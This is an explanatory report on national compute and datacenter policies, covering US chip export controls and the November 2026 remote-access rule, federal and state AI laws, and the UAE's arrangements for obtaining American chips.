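# National compute and datacenter policies and the international governance of advanced AI

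## What is compute, and why does its location matter for governing AI?

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Almost all of it comes from specialized chips in large datacenters. A datacenter stands in one country and draws its power there, but often belongs to a foreign company, so several governments may be able to regulate it. The United States controls who may buy or rent American chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accept American conditions to host those chips. China is replacing American chips with its own, and Japan subsidizes datacenters while imposing few duties on them. Any international agreement on advanced AI would have to work with these policies or get around them, since chips are the input to AI that a state can most readily stop at a border.

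### Chips, clusters and datacenters

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia sells most of them. Google's tensor processing units and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. One chip is of little use for a large model, so companies link thousands into a cluster that works on a single task. The datacenter is the building that houses the cluster, along with its power supply and cooling.

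OpenAI's Stargate datacenter in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, an older Nvidia model (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). The measure ignores memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

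Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, a cluster processes a very large amount of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, ranks building a new model from scratch as the most computationally intensive work in generative AI, often with many chips running in parallel for a long time. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user sends a question. Training is easier to locate because a large training run usually uses chips that are close together, whereas a single inference request needs little compute and a company can serve its users from many sites.

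*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) made the original case for governing AI through its hardware. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy or hide than software and data. Anyone with satellite images can see the substation, cooling plant and construction site that a large cluster needs. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and inspectors can count the ones that have arrived. The supply chain is also narrow. GovAI's summary of the same argument, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, stresses that very few companies can make the machines and chips on which everyone else depends. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

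Outsiders can find large AI datacenters fairly easily and have estimated their capacity, but they have much more trouble learning who owns or rents the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's datacenter in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI datacenter. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but is confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude.

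### Four points at which a state can act

A government can intervene when a company sells the chips. It can also use its authority over the territory where the datacenter stands, the company that operates it, or the electricity supply. These interventions apply at different times and to different parties.

A state that is home to a chip's designer, or to a supplier of a tool essential to making it, can block sales of the chip to other countries. American export controls are the main example. This power is greatest before delivery, because afterwards the buyer may resell the chips or rent them to someone the seller would have refused. The threat of losing access also gives customers good reason to look for a substitute.

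International law lets a state regulate what happens in datacenters on its territory, whoever owns them. The host state can send in inspectors, which no other government can do without its consent. It may not want to, however, since it has usually worked hard to attract the investment.

**Operator.** A state may also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that the companies running datacenters could act as intermediaries for governments by securing the hardware, keeping records of customers, verifying what AI developers report and cutting off those who break the rules. An operator already knows who is paying and how many chips they are using. Unlike a ban on sales, regulating operators reaches chips that are already in place.

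**Electricity.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI datacenter in ten countries and found that it depends most on how soon the datacenter starts running. A one-year delay would cost an American project roughly $550 million, about 5.5% of its value, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, though war in the Gulf could lengthen the wait in the UAE. A government that can speed up permits and grid connections therefore has something valuable to offer developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest asking for clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments in return. In principle, a government could also ask for security measures or customer records. Its bargaining position is much weaker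 once the datacenter is running, because the only threat left is to switch it off.

### Who has a claim on a datacenter

Many governments now say that they want compute sovereignty, meaning control over the compute on which they depend. The term is slippery. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break it into three levels:

- how much AI compute stands on a country's territory;
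- the nationality of the companies that own the datacenters;
- the nationality of the vendors whose chips are inside.

A census of nine large public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the global market, found 132 cloud regions (groups of linked datacenters) with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. But American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. If sovereignty requires both domestic soil and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. The list would be shorter still if sovereignty also required a domestic chip vendor, because most of the chips came from Nvidia. The census counts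 every region equally regardless of size and leaves out minor local providers, so it shows who has AI compute but is a poor guide to how much they have.

The three levels can give different countries a claim over the same building. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes Chinese companies renting American chips in Malaysia to develop their models, and says that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider, runs six datacenters in the country, three in the state of Johor. Suppose one of the Johor buildings holds Nvidia chips. Malaysia would have a claim because the building is on its soil. China would have one because the operator is Chinese, and Chinese law can compel Chinese companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The United States would have one if the chips' export license set conditions on their use. The operator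 could then receive an order from one government that another forbids it to follow.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how common such overlaps are. They searched 193 countries and found 775 datacenter projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The sample includes existing and planned projects up to the third quarter of 2024, representing $360 billion of investment. For each country, the researchers asked an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects", then read the underlying news articles and announcements. The wording of that query probably skews the sample towards projects that governments wanted to publicise.

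The team counted a company as an operator if it ran the datacenter or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. They assigned each operator to the country where it was headquartered. They started from a list of well-known providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the US and Huawei and Alibaba from China, and checked each case by hand.

American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, so their projects were more expensive than average. Among projects with a reported AI use, their share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of the value, nearly all of it inside China, and domestic operators as a whole operated 11%. No operator could be identified for 36% of the value, which is enough to shift every other figure. The paper's estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value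 appears to count Chinese companies in China as foreign, and without them the share is about 49%. The finding on chips is much clearer, since every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

Richardson and colleagues use these shares to estimate how far American legal authority might extend. They take an outside estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%, or 80% if they use the share for AI projects. They call this an initial estimate, and it assumes that investment is a fair proxy for compute. It could be too high because public data on Chinese datacenters are thin. It also covers only where the United States might have a legal basis to claim authority. Actual control would depend on enforcement and on the companies' cooperation, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have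 to negotiate with the host governments.

### Where the world's AI compute is

Epoch AI published the latest estimate of location in October 2026, using customs records to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. The table shows Epoch AI's shares beside the electrical power of all datacenters, which Interfax's *Япония планирует инвестировать $140 млрд в строительство ЦОД* attributes to the International Data Center Authority, an industry body. The two columns should not be mixed, because most datacenters were not built for AI.

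| | Share of world AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | Power of all datacenters, October 2026 (Interfax) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 29.2 GW |
| China | about 10%, including its own chips | 8.5 GW |
| Gulf states | no share given | no figure given |
| Japan | no share given | 1.7 GW |

The American lead over China is about seven to one in AI compute but only about three and a half to one in total power, so judging the AI race by power would greatly understate that lead. For the Gulf, most of the available figures describe planned capacity rather than working clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. Japan's role is small by any measure, and Epoch AI called it marginal in an earlier count of GPU clusters, from May 2025. That count gave China 15%, but it measured known clusters rather than chip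 deliveries, so the lower figure now does not show that China's share has fallen.

The new figures offer a rough check on Richardson and colleagues' inference. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, the other 18% is elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, about 82% of AI compute is either in the United States or operated by American companies, close to the 80% that the review suggested for AI datacenters. Ownership estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

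The location and ownership of chips do not determine who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes this about its own national totals, since many of the systems it lists are available over the cloud. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by iG, estimated that by the end of the year about 24% of China's computing capacity would come from datacenters abroad, accessed remotely.

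### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use compute to decide which models to regulate, regardless of where the cluster is. A training-compute threshold is the number of calculations in training above which the law places duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 calculations, a one followed by 25 zeros. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that above this threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and places additional obligations on the developer. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents.

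The total number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the length of the run. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach the European threshold in about 29 days. Reaching the Californian threshold would take them more than nine months, or about 29 days with 100,000 chips. A model between the two thresholds brings its developer extra duties in Europe but none under the Californian law.

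Training compute appeals to regulators as a measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model does. Checking the developer's figure is harder. The European rules cover a model on the European market even if its developer trained it in Texas, but officials in Brussels have no right to inspect a Texan datacenter. They must rely on the developer's own account unless the operator or the American government helps. Ansari also points out that the European threshold does not cover inference, although developers can now get better results from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Whether training compute is still a good measure of risk is disputed. The United States also had a federal reporting threshold, set at 10^26 operations by a 2023 executive order, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

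## How does the United States control compute at home and abroad?

The United States restricts where American AI chips can go, but does much less to restrict what companies do with them at home. Its main tool abroad is the export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a license and for which countries and customers. Since November 2026 it has also regulated foreign datacenters that rent chips to Chinese companies. At home, the federal government mostly tries to get datacenters built faster, while states impose the main legal duties on developers of advanced models.

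### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a license if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. BIS also began to require licenses for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, so a firm in Shanghai could not have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore without one. By 2026 the controls covered shipments to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

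The Biden administration tried to go much further in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a system of tiers, with 18 countries in the top tier and limits on how much computing power many of the others could import. The rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

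Chip companies strongly opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, their American trade body, complained that it put country quotas on mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology*, 2026). Producing a replacement took eighteen months.

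Meanwhile the administration was loosening the controls on direct sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license to sell it to China, and in August it agreed to grant licenses if Nvidia paid it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in exchange for a 25% share. The government collects that share as a tariff, because the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

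BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the H200 decision into a regulation in January. BIS would now consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, but the newest chips stayed off limits. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

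Chinese companies could also get around the ban on buying chips by renting computing capacity. BIS had long advised that selling this capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips because datacenters there were serving customers in China. Some chips probably also went on to China illegally, though companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could legally rent.

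In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026); the company says that its business is lawful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Within days, BIS released a rule on remote access and said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

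### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It also refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name since an executive order in September.

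Under the rule, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign datacenter if it knows that the datacenter provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including Russia, Iran and China, which is the only one that matters commercially.

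To calculate a chip's TPP, take its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. Nvidia's B300, a newer chip, works fastest on 4-bit numbers, at about 13,500 trillion operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, so 223 of them exceed the threshold.

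| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) × bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 223 |

The TPP figures and chip counts come from National Law Review. Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, and by the same count a Chinese customer could rent three full racks without triggering the requirement, but a fourth would trigger it.

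This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of advanced AI. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, 758 of them would need about 380 days to reach the European Union's training-compute threshold, and more than ten years to reach California's. They would draw roughly one megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at datacenters above ten megawatts. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a license.

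The 12 million threshold counts only the computing power that goes to covered companies, however large the datacenter. That computing power can be at one site or spread across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing a Chinese customer's 1,000 H100s between two connected buildings. It is less clear whether the operator must combine the computing power used by different Chinese customers. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) seems to add up the access of all covered companies. The answer could determine whether a large cloud provider with many small Chinese customers needs a license.

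### Who must check whom

A license requirement that depends on what the seller knows would normally give sellers a reason not to ask questions, which BIS has tried to prevent. "Knowledge" in export law already includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the new rule expects a chip seller to obtain the datacenter's know-your-customer records, which show who its customers are and who owns them. If the datacenter refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

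The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, not just the address of the head office. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule by spinning off a foreign affiliate. Holland & Knight notes that, according to the preamble, the rule may also apply to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. For example, if a European developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and supplies its model to a carmaker in Shenzhen, the chip seller is now expected to consider the carmaker, even if the Norwegian datacenter has never heard of it.

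The obligations continue after delivery. If a datacenter bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, which needs a license. This applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if someone else imported them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), putting the chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small American component is unavailable when someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

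Datacenters that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which legal prohibition these licenses would lift. The threat of restrictions still matters in practice, because a datacenter that cannot buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon lose its customers.

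The regulation has an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, which BIS considers less dangerous. The computing power must go exclusively to ranking, filtering or suggesting content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that also generates text or images does not qualify. Katten found an inconsistency, because the preamble suggests that datacenters serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days, whereas the regulation exempts them. The exclusion also depends on checking what customers are running as well as who they are, since the same GPUs can be switched from ranking videos to training a language model.

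### Five countries and the foundries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their planned use in the datacenter. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to end up with prohibited users. It will judge applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. A July 2026 rule treats the United Arab Emirates separately.

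Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the chips, recipients and quantities each month. They are not exempt from the remote-access control. An American cloud provider can therefore bring 10,000 B300s into Malaysia without a license, but needs one if it intends to rent 223 of them to a Chinese company. A Malaysian competitor needs a license to bring in even one chip. This gives American providers, which already run most of the world's cloud regions with AI chips, a substantial commercial advantage.

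A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted datacenter chips unless the manufacturer can prove otherwise, and the new rule removes some of the ways to do so. If the designer is in China or another restricted destination, including the five newly listed countries, the manufacturer will generally need the designer to be approved or authorized by BIS. Holland & Knight warns that the rule also affects Israeli designers, because companies from Israel cannot qualify for "authorized" status.

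### Arguments over the controls

BIS presents the remote-access control as a "logical extension" of the existing ones. A Chinese company may not buy the best chips through a foreign subsidiary, so it makes little sense to let the company rent them abroad. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to build models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. This is a good argument for regulating remote access, but it doesn't justify a threshold as low as 758 H100s, which is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

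One possible reason is that a customer can rent from several places, but the rule adds up computing power only across linked datacenters. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, and stay under the threshold at every one. Chips scattered this way would be poor for a large training run but good for running finished models. As a backstop, BIS can notify individual companies that they need a license.

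Lawyers have most criticized BIS's claim, in the preamble, that the 2023 controls always covered chips exported for a datacenter where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. For example, if a datacenter with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, those 600 provide only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but BIS would say that the datacenter's chips have needed a license since 2023. If a datacenter with 10,000 H100s rented 800 to the same company, the Chinese share would be 8%, so only the new threshold would apply.

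Many companies built datacenters on the opposite understanding. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions contestable. BIS is nevertheless inviting companies to report their own past violations, so they have to decide whether to disclose conduct that BIS's own published advice had suggested was legal. Penalties for export violations can be large. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid $252 million for illegal exports to China, which was twice the value of the goods and the most that the statute allowed.

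It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over cloud access, which suggests BIS thought it needed new legislation. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS responds that it is regulating the chips and their use, not the rental service. That argument seems strongest for new shipments, where its authority over the hardware is clear, and weakest for chips that have been in a foreign datacenter for years.

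Industry's other main objection is cost, because chip sellers, server makers, datacenters and their lenders must all now investigate customers with whom they may have no direct relationship. BIS's new rule does address part of the SIA's complaint about the Diffusion Rule, since most of the world can again buy advanced chips without a license and the new control considers both the customer and the amount of computing power. China's foreign ministry still objected, calling the rule "economic coercion", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

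People who want tighter controls mostly welcomed the rule but think it came late. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, a column for National Review, called it good and overdue. There is some evidence that it was overdue. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia had put the company on its own "no sell" list by June 2025, but the remote-access rule did not come until November 2026. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licenses, requiring Commerce to track chips after sale, and compelling allies to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

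The rule has some large gaps. National Law Review observes that it does not reach datacenters inside the United States, because chips that never leave the country have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could therefore rent one in Virginia without violating this rule. BIS will also consider remote-access licenses case by case, even for chips that it would normally refuse to license for sale to a Chinese company, so someone in Beijing has a better chance of getting permission to rent B300s than to buy them.

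The H200 policy is harder to reconcile with the rest. The administration is willing to let approved Chinese customers own H200s in China, where American inspectors cannot easily visit, yet it requires a license before a Thai datacenter can rent them 758 of the same chip. Trump defended the sales on the day BIS released the new rule, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). The case for selling is that Nvidia earns money and Chinese developers remain dependent on American technology. If that is right, it applies at least as well to renting, where the operator can also cut the customer off. If Chinese access to H200s is dangerous, charging a 25% tariff on the sales does not reduce the danger.

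### Building datacenters at home

A company needs no license to buy AI chips for use in the United States, and federal policy aims to get datacenters built faster. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which covers AI datacenters that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines and plants that serve them. He told agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review, and the Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to make federal land available. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for datacenters, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

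Federal land could have given the government useful leverage over AI companies. President Biden's order of January 2025 offered them land if they brought new clean power and met security standards. President Trump revoked that order without replacing its conditions, so the government now offers the land and faster permits while asking for less in return.

Electricity is the harder problem because datacenters can wait years for a grid connection, and authority over the grid is split between federal regulators, the states and regional operators. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to write national rules for connecting customers that need more than 20 megawatts. He proposed faster treatment for those that bring their own power plants or agree to cut their use when supplies are short. A Texas law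 passed that summer covers customers that need 75 megawatts or more and lets the grid operator disconnect new ones in an emergency.

Counties and cities decide whether a company can build a datacenter on private land, and an executive order cannot grant that permission for them. Residents increasingly object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous year. These totals don't separate cancelled projects from late ones, but delay alone is expensive, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates show. Local governments may therefore do more to slow the growth of American compute than any federal agency, even if they have no interest in AI safety.

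### Duties on developers of advanced models

None of these policies specifies what a developer may train or release. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came closest at the federal level, but the November rule removed it. A company that trains a model in Texas can send the weights to many countries without the kind of license it might need to send its chips there.

The most important state law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. It imposes extra duties on covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find from using their models internally, which matters when a company's best model is unreleased. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident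 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that can afford to develop a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee developers. Both laws rely largely on disclosure and do not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model.

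The Trump administration argues that different rules in every state will hold back American companies. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a federal law that would do so.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals now before Congress or in draft. All would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand before something has gone wrong:

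- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

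The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would not cover a developer's strongest model if the developer kept it for internal use, whereas evaluators inside the company could examine it. Any of the three bills would also give the new powers to the department that oversees chip exports, an area in which the Treasury and the National Security Council have just had to write the remote-access rule themselves.

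## What do the Gulf states accept in return for American chips?

American AI companies struggle to get land, grid connections and local permission at home. The Gulf monarchies can supply all of these, along with cheap energy and money from large sovereign wealth funds, but they make no advanced chips. To get American chips, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has steered its main AI company away from Chinese suppliers, promised to invest in datacenters in the United States and accepted American limits on who may use the hardware. Washington has given the UAE a standing exemption from licensing for named buyers. Saudi Arabia still needs licenses, as do Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, whose projects are smaller.

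### G42's break with Huawei

The UAE's main AI company is G42, an Abu Dhabi group that builds datacenters and rents out computing power through its subsidiary Core42. G42 used to work with Huawei. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, which agreed to use American rather than Chinese technology, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

G42 had a strong reason to agree. In October 2023 BIS had extended its chip controls to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, among other countries. It had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. A company in Abu Dhabi could still buy from Huawei, but BIS might then refuse it a license for Nvidia's chips.

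In 2024 BIS also offered Middle Eastern datacenters a way to avoid applying for every shipment. A datacenter could become a "validated end user" if it disclosed its current and potential customers, reported to BIS and let American officials inspect the site. Its government might have to give assurances too, and BIS would cap the number of chips. The conditions were unusually explicit, but the November 2026 rule abolished the scheme for datacenters.

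President Trump took a different approach when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a 5-gigawatt campus. The UAE promised to protect American technology better against diversion, and to build or finance datacenters in the United States at least as large as those it would get at home. Core42 has made its own modest start on American datacenters. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication, reports that the company is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

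The first large project on the Emirati campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent. OpenAI's datacenter in Texas has about 2 kilowatts of capacity per chip. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned capacity, so G42 would have needed further approvals from Washington to fill the rest.

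### Who in the UAE can buy without a license

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members, mostly close American allies, can use the most exceptions to the export rules. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for it for years. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS cited as its reasons the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and its own export controls.

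Beyond AI chips, the new status also makes it easier for approved recipients to get certain military goods, satellites and nuclear power equipment. Moving to A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted only a list of approved recipients. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) similarly disputes press reports that described the hardware as license-free for the whole country.

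| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | – |
| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

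The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the shipment) and every end user are on the list. The buyer and any middlemen do not have to be. G42 can therefore receive chips for its own use without a license, but a shipment it received for a state-owned oil company would need one. Anthropic is not on the list, although MGX has invested in it. A company can ask BIS to add it, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

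In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" within 270 days, by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The regulation itself is a little stricter, because their exemption ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS does not explain in either text how an Emirati group becomes a U.S. company. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

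### The UAE under the November 2026 rule

Law firms describe the UAE's position under the later remote-access rule differently. Holland & Knight lists a "new license requirement" for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies. Legal 500 reports that the rule preserves the country's favorable treatment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) does not mention the UAE, and BIS's summary does not list it among the five newly restricted countries.

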